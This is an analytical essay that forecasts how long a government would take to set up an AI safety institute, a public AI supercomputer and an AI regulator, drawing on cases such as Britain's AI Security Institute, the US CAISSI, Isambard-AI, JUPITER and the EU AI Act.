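AI safety institutes should be the quickest AI institutions to set up, because they need no new law and very little equipment. About ten countries have founded one since 2023, enough for a small reference class. Britain's is the easiest to follow because its chair published a progress report every few months.

### Britain, month by month

British ministers announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, started on 12 June 2023, according to the science department, DSIT. The taskforce then had one researcher with experience of the most advanced models, a PhD student who had paused his studies to join in April. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

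| Months since announcement | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jun 2023 | Chair starts, one researcher in the department |
| 5 | Sep 2023 | First progress report |
| 7 | Nov 2023 | Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| 10 | Feb 2024 | 23 technical researchers, tests of unreleased models under way |
| 13 | May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers, first published evaluations |
| 19 | Nov 2024 | 16 models tested |
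| 32 | Dec 2025 | More than 30 models tested |
| 35 or earlier | Mar 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |

The Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) covered 11 weeks. The taskforce measured its team by the members' combined experience of frontier AI research, which had reached 50 years. That figure rose to 150 years by the end of October (Hogarth, 2023, *Frontier AI Taskforce*), but only to 168 by January. The taskforce had been hiring to a deadline, the international AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and hiring slowed once the summit was over.

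Some of the taskforce's early capacity came from universities and other outside organisations. The research director kept his professorship at Oxford, and a Cambridge academic went back to his university after six months. A third recruit, whom ministers had named as a research director in October, had moved to a looser arrangement by February. Outside organisations also built many of the first tests. The taskforce had 11 partners by the summit and over 20 by February 2024. While the team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, a minister said the department had only 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament.

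The date of the first output depends on what counts as output. The team gave demonstrations at the summit in month 7 and was testing unreleased models by month 10, but it published neither the method nor the results of those tests. The first output to meet the minimum standard of a published test came in May 2024 (month 13), when the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported test results for models that were already public.

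### Did Britain meet its staffing goal?

In February 2024, Hogarth set a goal of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year (*AI Safety Institute*, 2024). It is unclear whether the institute met it. *Our First Year*, a review by Ilott and Leung, gives the number of models staff had tested but no headcount.

The institute probably ended 2024 near the bottom of its range or just below it. The team grew by about two people a month between February and May 2024, and at that pace it would have had about 45 researchers in December 2024. Between May 2024 and March 2026 it grew by slightly more than three a month on average, which would have given it about 53. Reaching 60 would have taken four hires a month from May 2024, faster than the average for any period with published figures.

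The institute is now much larger. DSIT reports over 100 technical staff, although The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May. The institute's budget is £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and some gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

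The institute has also become fast. It published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The government had spent three years preparing by then, so others that want to respond to a new model within a week may also need years of preparation.

### The United States

The American government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute had a director by February 2024. In November 2024 it published its first evaluation, a joint test with its British counterpart of a new version of Claude. With around a dozen staff, the American institute took 12 months to go from announcement to first evaluation, one month less than Britain's.

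The US institute then fared much worse. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office, and that June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In autumn 2026 the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

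By August 2026 CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. It had not resumed publishing them by early November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that this will let politicians soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and influence.

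CAISSI still does some work. In June it assessed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and in October Scale AI published 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The questions test how much a model helps with work that could be useful or dangerous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the two had announced their agreement in February 2025. Their first joint product therefore took 20 months, longer than Britain took to get from a ministerial announcement to published evaluations.

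A House of Representatives committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 for a bill that would put the centre into law and rename it again. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which its sponsor called insufficient. Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year, and for 2026 it provided up to $10 million.

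### Five other countries

| Country | Announced | Started work | Host | First published test | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Apr 2023 | Jun 2023 | Science ministry | May 2024 | 13 |
| United States | Nov 2023 | Feb 2024 | Standards agency | Nov 2024 | 12 |
| Japan | Dec 2023 | Feb 2024 | Government IT agency | by Jul 2025 | 19 |
| Canada | Apr 2024 | Nov 2024 | Industry ministry | by Jul 2025 | 15 |
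| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | University | Nov 2024 | 6 |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Nov 2024 | Government research institute | by Jul 2025 | 14 |
| India | Jan 2025 | – | Network of universities | – | over 22 |

Japan's institute published guidance before it produced results. It released guides to evaluating AI systems and to testing their defences by attacking them in September 2024, nine months after the institute was announced. Singapore was fastest because it named a research centre that had existed since 2022 as its AI safety institute. Six months later, that centre joined the British and American institutes in testing one of Meta's models.

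Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Britain announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, six months before the institute opened. South Korea opened its institute, planned for about 30 staff, at a government laboratory six months after its president promised one. India's ministers chose a network of universities with no single office, so its start date and first test are hard to identify.

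Canada, Japan and South Korea took part in a joint test of AI agents that the institutes' international network published in July 2025, and the table uses that date for all three. A joint test is easier than testing alone because the partners share the design. All three may have published something suitable a little earlier, so their times are upper limits. Headcount data are too incomplete to compare.

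### Why the results differ

The British and American institutes each faced a change of government at almost the same age. Labour replaced the Conservatives 15 months after ministers announced the British taskforce, and Trump took office 14 months after the American announcement. When Labour took over, the British institute had over 30 researchers, and the new ministers planned to put it into law. When Trump took office, the American institute had around a dozen staff, and he had campaigned against his predecessor's AI policy. The British institute's size may have protected it, but the incoming government's attitude probably mattered more.

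Both institutes began with a sponsor at the top of government, but the British one made more use of it. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. His director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office. AI companies had promised access to their models before the taskforce had a research team, and the prime minister announced the promise himself. This support has continued since Rishi Sunak, who created the institute, left office. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the second prime minister since Sunak, asked the institute to publish a briefing letter he had received on the growing risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

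Leadership turnover explains less than it seems to, because Britain has had plenty of it too. Adam Beaumont, an intelligence official, had replaced Ilott by the end of 2025, and de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the current directors. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the chief technology officer, had given up her full-time post in September. But most of these people stayed in or close to government, whereas the directors in the United States left. Leung became the institute's vice-chair, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would run a new AI team at the centre of government.

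Pay matters, but the British ceiling of £145,000 is roughly the same as the top of the ordinary American federal pay scale, a little under $200,000. The number of posts is the bigger difference. Thirty people at $195,000 would cost $5.9 million, well over half of CAISSI's budget, before pensions, computing or contractors. Most rich countries could easily find the £4.35 million needed to pay thirty people the British maximum, but would find it harder to recruit thirty qualified people who will accept that salary.

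The British taskforce had to follow normal spending rules, including the Treasury's controls, and its host department's top official remained answerable for the money. So relaxed rules, which helped the fast emergency programmes, don't explain Britain's speed. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea benefited from being hosted by research organisations that already had scientists, laboratories and payrolls.

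### Access depends on goodwill

No institute here has the legal power to make a company hand over a model. At the Bletchley summit, nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before and after release, and the British institute has since signed agreements with the main developers. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute's director credits the quality of its tests for the developers' continued cooperation. Companies also get free expert help, since the institute privately tells them about weaknesses they can then fix.

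In September 2026 the White House interrupted this arrangement by asking American developers to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access returned after 17 days. By 12 October the British were testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The interruption was short, but it lasted nearly three times as long as the institute took to publish its findings on Mythos.

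A smaller country would be in a much weaker position. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos. A new institute in a smaller country would probably be limited to testing public models and those whose weights anyone can download. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with no special access could therefore still study dangerous abilities, but usually only after people had begun using them.

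### Whether to wait for a law

A law could give an institute the right to demand models and stop the next minister from quietly ending its work. CAISSI lacks the second protection because no statute requires it to have a permanent director or publish reports. The government can therefore leave the post empty or stop the reports without breaking the law.

The main argument against a law is the delay. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the British institute on a statutory footing. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that it still had no power to compel access. Breese reported in October 2026, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that ministers were struggling to agree how far AI rules should go or which risks they should cover. ARIA waited 23 months for its act. If the institute had waited for a law, it would have missed more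 than two years of testing, and the law's drafters would have known much less about what testers need.

A statute can also make an institute harder to change. In 2025 ministers narrowed the British institute's remit towards security and crime, including work with the Home Office, without needing a vote in Parliament. Some people disliked the change, but the same freedom would let ministers add a new danger to the remit within weeks. The American bill would limit how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor proposed removing the limit but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right number.

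Legal powers might also make companies less open. Developers may share more with a tester that can't punish them, and the British institute has been careful never to certify a model as safe. There is little evidence for this worry, because no country has had a tester with legal powers for long. A stronger objection is that British legal powers would not have settled the September dispute. OpenAI and Google would have faced a British demand and a White House request to refuse it, and the British penalty would have had to outweigh the displeasure of their own government. A middle-sized country would need a penalty even larger relative to its market, and a company could respond by launching there late.

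It is better to open an institute first and legislate once it has published some tests. South Korea did roughly this, opening its institute in November 2024 and giving it a legal basis through a general AI law that took effect in January 2026. The first law can be short. A duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would address most of what went wrong in the United States, and neither requires agreement on how to regulate AI. But a statute gives limited protection, as the attempted cuts at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed.

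Ministers can also add AI measures to a bill already on the legislative schedule. The British government plans to add rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses to a cybersecurity bill, Muncaster reports. That would give officials information from companies that is useful to testers, but not access to models.

### A forecast for a middle-sized country

Suppose a country of about 25 million people announces an institute in December 2026. Ministers put it inside an existing ministry, fund 40 technical posts and do not seek a new law. The forecast covers two milestones: the institute's first published evaluation that includes a method and a result, and 30 technical staff at work.

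**First published evaluation.** The table gives six finished cases, at 6, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 19 months, and India, which counts as unfinished at 22 months. The Kaplan-Meier median is 14 months. It is unclear how to treat India, but leaving it out would lower the median only to 13. The best-fitting lognormal curve has its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 8, 14 and 24 months.

The founders of a new institute have some advantages that the British lacked. They can download Inspect, the British institute's testing software, for free, and join a network that runs joint tests. Burnham has also offered other countries the British institute's expertise. But the seven countries in the table were among the keenest, and a government that has waited until now may be less committed. These effects roughly cancel out, leaving the median about the same. Six finished cases are too few to show how long a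 slow country might take, so 30 months is a safer 90th percentile than 24.

Only Britain has a well-documented date for reaching **30 technical staff**, at 13 months. CAISSI has probably never reached that number, given its budget, so the estimate has to come from the pace of hiring. Britain went from one researcher to just over 30 in 11 months, or 2.6 a month, with a prime minister's backing and a summit to prepare for. Another new British team, which builds AI tools for public services, grew more slowly, from 30 staff in November 2023 to just over 40 the following September, or about one person a month (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). It had then reached a little over 60% of its target.

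For a country with a smaller pool of researchers, a reasonable middle estimate is half the British institute's pace, or 1.3 hires a month. Finding a head and advertising the posts would take four months and hiring another 23, for a median of 27 months. Matching Britain's 13 months would be an excellent result, so it can serve as the 10th percentile. A lognormal curve through those two points puts the 90th percentile at 56 months.

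| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published evaluation | month 8 (Aug 2027) | month 14 (Feb 2028) | month 30 (Jun 2029) |
| 30 technical staff | month 13 (Jan 2028) | month 27 (Mar 2029) | month 56 (Aug 2031) |

At the median, the institute would publish its first test with about 13 technical staff, roughly as many as the American institute had when it published its own. The staffing forecast is the weaker of the two and depends heavily on the hiring rate. Its median would be 34 months at one hire a month and 19 months at two. A minister could shorten that time by naming the head on the day of the announcement and choosing a host that can already hire scientists. A bigger budget won't help much if the pay rules stay the same.

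**Loss of the mandate.** These dates assume that the institute survives. Here, an institute loses its mandate if, within three years, the government closes it, takes away its job of testing advanced models, or lets it stop publishing for at least three months. Of the seven institutes in the table, only the American one has met this definition, in its third year. That is a rate of 14%, but a record this short can easily mislead. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary loss and one imaginary survival, which gives 2 out of 9, or 22%. Four of the seven institutes are less than three years old and could still lose their mandates in time to count, so 25% is a fair forecast. None of the seven has been closed or has lost its testing job. For those two outcomes alone, the same rule gives 11%, and 15% is reasonable after the same allowance for age.

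The staffing curve gives a 69% chance of 30 technical staff by month 36. Multiplying that by the 75% chance that the institute keeps its mandate gives 52%. So if the government announces its institute this month, there is about an even chance that in December 2029 it will have 30 technical staff and still be doing the job ministers described.

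## Forecast a public computing facility

Unlike a safety institute, a public supercomputer can't produce anything until its building, power and chips are all in place. Governments have bought several very large machines in the past decade, enough to form a small reference class.

### From the budget to the first job

A purchase starts with a case for funding, but ministers may announce the money before officials have finished that case. In June 2025, UK ministers promised £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). UKRI (2026), the public research funder that will own the machine, later told suppliers that the tender date still depended on the science ministry and the Treasury approving the business case. The competition opened at the end of July 2026, 13 months after the promise.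 The computer accounts for £300–330 million of the budget including tax, so more than half of the money is for other things.

Preparing the site and its power supply can take as long as building the computer. Builders started work in Edinburgh on 25 May 2026 and have 82 weeks, until 17 December 2027, to finish, according to Stotles, a database of public contracts. EPCC (2026), the university centre that will run the machine, says the work will raise the capacity of one computer room from 6 to 30 megawatts (MW), with 24 MW for the supercomputer. Cooling and electrical equipment fill about 70% of the building. The university already had a large enough power supply, which it installed in 2020 for another project.

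Before the tender, the buyer has to decide how to compare bids. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) describes how the Jülich research centre in Germany did this for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine (one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, or one exaflop). Staff prepared 16 scientific programs as tests, dropped four, and added seven simpler speed tests. They ranked the bids mainly by how much of this work each proposed machine would do over its lifetime for the money. The tender opened in January 2023, and the buyers signed a contract that October.

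The wait between contract and delivery varies most. It was 29 months for Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and 57 months for El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Shortages of cheap parts can cause the delay. Oak Ridge's *The Journey to Frontier* reports that the supplier's managers told a visiting scientist in May 2021 that they could not find 150 essential parts. The Defense Production Act, an emergency law, had helped Frontier's team get processors ahead of other buyers, but the missing parts were everyday items such as gaskets and voltage regulators.

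Then engineers have to make the whole machine work together. The last of Frontier's 74 cabinets arrived on 18 October 2021, and the team hoped to finish the following month. In February 2022 the parts worked individually but not together. About 50 engineers worked 16-hour shifts, seven days a week. In May the machine was still running at barely half the promised speed, but on 27 May it passed one exaflop.

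Acceptance is when the buyer agrees that the supplier has met the contract, and it may not coincide with the opening ceremony. The German chancellor inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, when selected users had been working on it since May. *kick-off JAIF*, an announcement by a project partner, put full technical acceptance in February 2026. Ordinary users may wait even longer. Frontier opened fully in April 2023, with more than 1,200 users, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That was 11 months after its record run.

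| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Public commitment to tender | 7 (JUPITER), 13 (Edinburgh) |
| Tender to contract | 9 (JUPITER), about 6 (Edinburgh, planned) |
| Building work | 9 (JUPITER), 19 (Edinburgh, planned) |
| Contract to last delivery | 29 (Frontier), 57 (El Capitan) |
| Last delivery to acceptance | 5 (El Capitan) |
| Last delivery to opening for users | 10 (El Capitan), 18 (Frontier), 19 (Aurora) |

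JUPITER's first row starts in June 2022, when its backers chose Jülich as the host. The rows overlap, so adding them up overstates the total time. In Edinburgh, for example, construction began two months before the tender.

### Planned and actual dates

The next table compares each machine's earliest clear date with what happened. Where a plan named only a year, the delay runs from December of that year.

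| Machine | Announced | First planned date | Actual date | Months late | Change of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Apr 2015 | Open in 2018 | Jan 2025 | 73 | From 0.18 to 1 exaflop |
| Frontier | May 2019 | Delivered by Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | 3 | None |
| El Capitan | Aug 2019 | In production by late 2023 | Mar 2025 | 15 | None, but the buyer chose the processors after signing |
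| JUPITER | Jun 2022 | – | Sep 2025 | – | None, but one part came later |
| Isambard-AI | Sep 2023 | Open by end of 2024 | Jul 2025 | 7 | None |
| Edinburgh | Oct 2023 | First phase in 2025 | Early 2028 (planned) | 27 (planned) | From 1 exaflop to a size that depends on the bids |

A dash means there is no clear date to compare. El Capitan's actual date is when it moved to Livermore's classified network, where its main users work. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) still called those users early users that summer, so the full delay may be longer.

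Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is the worst case. In Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora*, the US Department of Energy announced a $200 million machine that would be open to all scientists in 2018. Intel then dropped the processor the design relied on. In 2019, Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer* announced a replacement more than five times as fast, to be delivered in 2021 under a contract worth over $500 million. Intel's next generation of chips was late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers*, the hardware was in place in June 2023 and reached one exaflop in May 2024. Argonne opened it to researchers in January 2025, nearly ten years after the first announcement.

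Three of the machines have both an original planned opening date and an actual one, so we can use them to test the Treasury's 54% uplift for equipment. Isambard-AI took 22 months instead of 15 (a 47% overrun), El Capitan took 67 instead of 52 (29%), and Aurora took 117 instead of 44 (166%). The median overrun is 47%, reasonably close to the uplift, but the uplift would have been far too small for Aurora. Isambard-AI's overrun is probably understated, because its planned date comes from *Isambard-AI* (2024), which the machine's builders wrote some months after the announcement.

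Frontier's three months also understate its set-up time, because the table starts with the contract. Oak Ridge Today reports that planning began in early 2017 and that the department approved the project late that year. Frontier fully opened more than five years after that approval.

Politics has delayed the Edinburgh machine more than engineering has. The Conservative government chose the site in October 2023, and the Labour government shelved the project in August 2024 and revived it ten months later. The schedule has since slipped again. In 2025 UKRI expected the supply contract to start on 1 September 2026, but EPCC now expects to name the winning supplier in early 2027.

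EPCC still plans to open the service in the first three months of 2028. If the builders hand over the room on the contract date, the supplier will have less than four months to install, test and open the machine. El Capitan took five months just to get from its last delivery to acceptance. EPCC's staff may get into the building earlier, since EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gave autumn 2027 as the expected date for the site to be ready. An opening in the second half of 2028 still seems more likely than one in the first quarter. The existing national machine, ARCHER2, reached its closing date in November 2026, more than a year before its successor is due. EPCC's director calls the decision to close it inexplicable, but says the delay has helped by giving researchers time to adapt many of their programs to the kind of chips the new machine will use.

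### Why Isambard-AI was faster than Aurora

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, was ready in less than a fifth of the time Aurora took. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives three to five years as the usual time from funding to deployment for such systems. That claim is fair, since the other four finished machines in the table took more than three years from announcement to opening.

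Most of the difference comes from whether the chips were available. Bristol ordered Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a general processor with an AI chip and which Nvidia was already selling. Argonne twice signed for chips that Intel had yet to make. JUPITER involved both kinds of purchase. Its main part, which uses about 24,000 of the same Nvidia chips as Isambard-AI, opened in 2025. That December, Jülich had still not installed a smaller part that uses Rhea1, a new processor from the European company SiPearl.

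Construction did not delay the American machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan* records that the laboratory finished the power and cooling upgrade on time in 2022, for less than its $100 million budget. El Capitan's last computing parts arrived in May 2024. The laboratory's *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019) shows that the buyer and supplier signed a $600 million contract before choosing the processors.

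Isambard-AI was built quickly even though Bristol started with a worse site than Argonne, whose computing centre had been running since 2006. Bristol had land on a science park but, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, no data centre or operational team in late 2023. It caught up by using a modular hall, a data centre that a factory builds in sections and trucks deliver to a concrete base. The team could assemble the sections while Nvidia's chips were on order. Nvidia says groundworks began in June 2024 and the full 5 MW system was completed in June 2025. Nvidia credits the project's speed partly to early chip orders, from which it profits, but its dates agree with the university's. JUPITER's modular hall was usable nine months after construction began. Edinburgh's conventional building should take more than twice as long.

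Isambard-AI was also helped by its smaller size, with 5,448 AI chips compared with Aurora's 63,744. Frontier's months of debugging suggest that a machine gets much harder to finish as the number of parts that must work together grows. A government that wants 60,000 chips should therefore not expect to match Bristol's timetable, even if it copies everything else Bristol did.

### Access without a new machine

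A government can give researchers computing time without building anything. The American government did this with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing, data and models. In June 2021 it set up a task force to design the scheme. The task force reported in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the scheme, instead opened a pilot in January 2024 with resources from federal agencies and technology companies.

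The NAIRR pilot gave its first research projects resources in May 2024, 35 months after the task force began. JUPITER also took 35 months from the choice of its host to its first outside users, but more than half of NAIRR's time was spent on planning. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, or roughly 30 a month.

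The pilot's permanent successor has taken much longer. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), posted on 2 September 2025, invited bids to run an operations centre. NSF announced the winner, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, a year later. The centre gets $35 million over five years to run a national portal, train users and coordinate the other organisations that supply the computing. It took 63 months to get from the task force to an operator.

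The European Union's "AI factories" offer computing and free expert help to companies and researchers, but some use an existing supercomputer and others need a new one. *JUPITER* (2025), from the EU's joint supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, counted 13 factories under way in September 2025, and the EU chose six more that October. Germany's factory could use the existing JUPITER supercomputer as soon as it had staff, while Finland's needs a new machine. The EU chose the Finnish factory in December 2024, and EuroHPC picked the French company Bull to lead the €387 million contract 21 months later, according to Kelly (2026), *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. The supplier still has to build and install the machine.

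The EU's planned "gigafactories" would be far larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission announced them in February 2025 and had received 76 expressions of interest by June. Governments then had to amend the law behind EuroHPC, and did so in January 2026, 11 months after the announcement. No public machine in the reference class is that big, so JUPITER's 39 months is better read as a minimum for a gigafactory than as a typical time.

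India's government mostly rents its public computing capacity. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.2 billion over five years and a target of at least 10,000 chips. Officials invited private data centre companies to offer capacity at set prices, and the state pays part of the bill for approved users. The online portal opened in March 2025, 12 months after approval, and by the end of that year the government counted about 38,000 chips. That count covers chips companies have offered, and researchers may be using far fewer. Even so, in under two years India had more AI chips on offer than any European government has built for itself.

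A government that rents computing pays the companies a margin, owns no machine at the end, and may face higher prices when demand for chips is high. Cloud capacity scattered among several firms is also poorly suited to training one very large model, which needs thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them. These drawbacks matter little for the many researchers who need a few dozen chips for a few weeks.

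### What governments can copy from private builders

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in about four months, then doubled the number in roughly three more. This cluster, Colossus, initially had more than 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI and took a third of the time Bristol needed from groundworks to a working system. The four months cover only the work on site, not the time xAI spent raising money and finding a location, whereas Isambard-AI's 22 months run from a minister's announcement.

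A government could use several of xAI's methods. The company bought chips that were already on sale and put them in an empty factory, so it didn't have to construct a building. It brought the chips into use in stages and did as much of the work as possible in parallel. Bristol did most of this on a smaller scale. A ministry could also order chips before its data hall is ready, but if the hall is late, the chips will lose value in storage and auditors would notice the loss.

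Purchasing rules cause only part of the delay. In July 2026 UKRI exempted the Edinburgh computer from Britain's normal procurement law on national security grounds. It still expects to take about half a year to choose a supplier, because officials want competing bids and have to be able to defend their choice. Musk could pick a supplier in an afternoon and answer to a handful of investors if he chose badly. A finance minister could give officials similar freedom for one project, but probably only until the first expensive mistake. A government that buys 5,000 chips also has less bargaining power with Nvidia than a company that buys 100,000 and plans to buy more.

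Electricity is the main constraint. Money can speed up a factory or a delivery, but a new high-voltage connection needs planning consent, transformers and often work on lines that other customers share, which takes several years in many rich countries. xAI's Memphis site had far too little grid power for its Colossus cluster in 2024, so the company ran the cluster largely on gas turbines until the local utility could supply more. Environmental groups accused xAI of running turbines without the air permits it needed. A ministry that ran turbines without the required permits would be breaking rules that its own government enforces, and a court could order it to switch the cluster off.

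Governments have an advantage over companies because they own laboratories, military bases and former power station sites that already have large power connections, and they can change the rules about who gets connected next. Britain put its first "AI Growth Zone", an area with faster planning and power connections for data centres, at the government's fusion laboratory in Culham. Edinburgh's supply, installed years before ministers promised the university this machine, shows how much time an existing connection can save. A state that might want a cluster in 2030 should secure the power now, since a spare connection is cheap compared with the chips and has other uses.

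### A forecast for 10,000 chips

Suppose a government commits money in December 2026 to a cluster of 10,000 current AI chips, with a site and host institution already chosen. At Isambard-AI's cost per chip, the whole project would cost about £410 million, but newer chips are more expensive. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kW, so the cluster's 139 racks would draw about 17 MW, or around 20 MW with cooling and storage. Assume first that the site has this much power available.

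A facility counts as open when an outside user with an ordinary allocation runs the first job on the full machine. The five finished machines in the table took 22, 39, 47, 67 and 117 months from announcement to opening. Edinburgh's was still unfinished after 38 months. The Kaplan-Meier median is 47 months.

That class includes three machines whose makers had to wait for new chips, a delay a sensible buyer can avoid. The two closest cases, Isambard-AI and JUPITER, took 22 and 39 months, a geometric mean of about 29. The reason the two groups differ is fairly well understood, so even two cases deserve a good deal of weight. Giving the narrow class half the weight (k = 2 in the formula for small classes) produces a median of 37 months. JUPITER's steps give a similar total of 35 months, with 7 to open the tender, 9 more to sign the contract and 19 more to admit early users.

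Isambard-AI's 22 months can serve as the 10th percentile, because the project started unusually quickly and its chips were ready to ship. A lognormal curve through those two points puts the 90th percentile at 62 months.

| Chance of opening, if the project survives | Month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | Oct 2028 |
| 50% | 37 | Jan 2030 |
| 90% | 62 | Feb 2032 |

A new administration stopped one of the six governments' projects in the table, which gives a 25% chance of cancellation by Laplace's rule. The British government revived that project within a year, and about a fifth of the large British projects that ended last year closed early, so 20% is a reasonable figure. Allowing for a 20% chance of cancellation lowers the chance of opening by January 2030 to 40%. The chance of opening reaches 50% in month 42, or June 2030.

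If the site has no suitable power supply, the speed of the tender matters much less. Suppose the grid company needs four years to provide 20 MW, and the supplier then takes six months to install and test the machine, about as long as El Capitan took from last delivery to acceptance. The facility could open no earlier than month 54, in June 2031, however quickly officials choose a supplier. In that case they should delay the chip order, because the chips would otherwise spend two years or more in storage.

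**Age of the chips.** Nvidia has released a new family of AI chips about every two years: Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. If a buyer signs a contract for the newest family on sale and the machine opens 20 months later, the chance that a newer family has gone on sale in between is about 20/24, or 83%. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both opened in 2025 with chips from the Hopper family, after Blackwell had reached customers. In the forecast above, officials would sign a contract for Rubin chips in spring 2028 and open the machine in January 2030. Nvidia plans to release Rubin's successor in 2028, before the machine would open.

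A government can cut this risk to about 38% by waiting until, say, nine months before opening to specify the chip in the contract. It then has to choose from chips already on sale. If it orders the next family in advance, it may get newer chips, but it takes the same risk that delayed Aurora. Waiting for the new family before signing doesn't help, since the same odds apply to the family after that. Having older chips is also less of a problem for a shared research service than for a company racing to train the largest model. Most academic users gain far more from having any large machine than from having the latest one.

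The government will probably open part of the cluster before the rest, because ministers want to show progress. Isambard-AI's first phase had 168 chips, about 3% of the total, and outside users were running pilot jobs on it roughly 14 months after the announcement. A similar first phase could open in early 2028. Anyone betting on the opening date should agree beforehand whether a first phase counts. Renting capacity as well, as India did, could start within a year and would better serve researchers who need more than a pilot before 2030.

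## Forecast an AI regulator

A government can open a safety institute or buy a supercomputer under powers it already has, but it usually needs a new law before it can regulate AI companies. The EU AI Act is the best-documented case, because it has gone from a draft to enforcement powers over the makers of advanced models.

### From proposal to first request

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how governments apply it. The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, then took effect in stages.

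| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | 21 Apr 2021 | 0 | – |
| Act enters into force | 1 Aug 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models begin | 2 Aug 2025 | 51 | 12 |
| AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 Aug 2026 | 63 | 12 |
| AI Office sends its first formal information requests | 24 Aug 2026 | 64 | under 1 |

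Negotiations took 39 of the 64 months. Legislators deliberately set aside the next 24 so that companies could prepare to comply and the Commission to enforce. Only the last three weeks depended on how fast the AI Office worked.

The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added a chapter on such models, which became law 20 months after that. They could move this quickly because they already had a bill to amend. However, the 39 months leave out earlier work, since the Commission had set out its plans in a policy paper in February 2020. Counting from that paper, as with Ofcom's online safety law, the act took 53 months to become law and the first requests came after 78 months.

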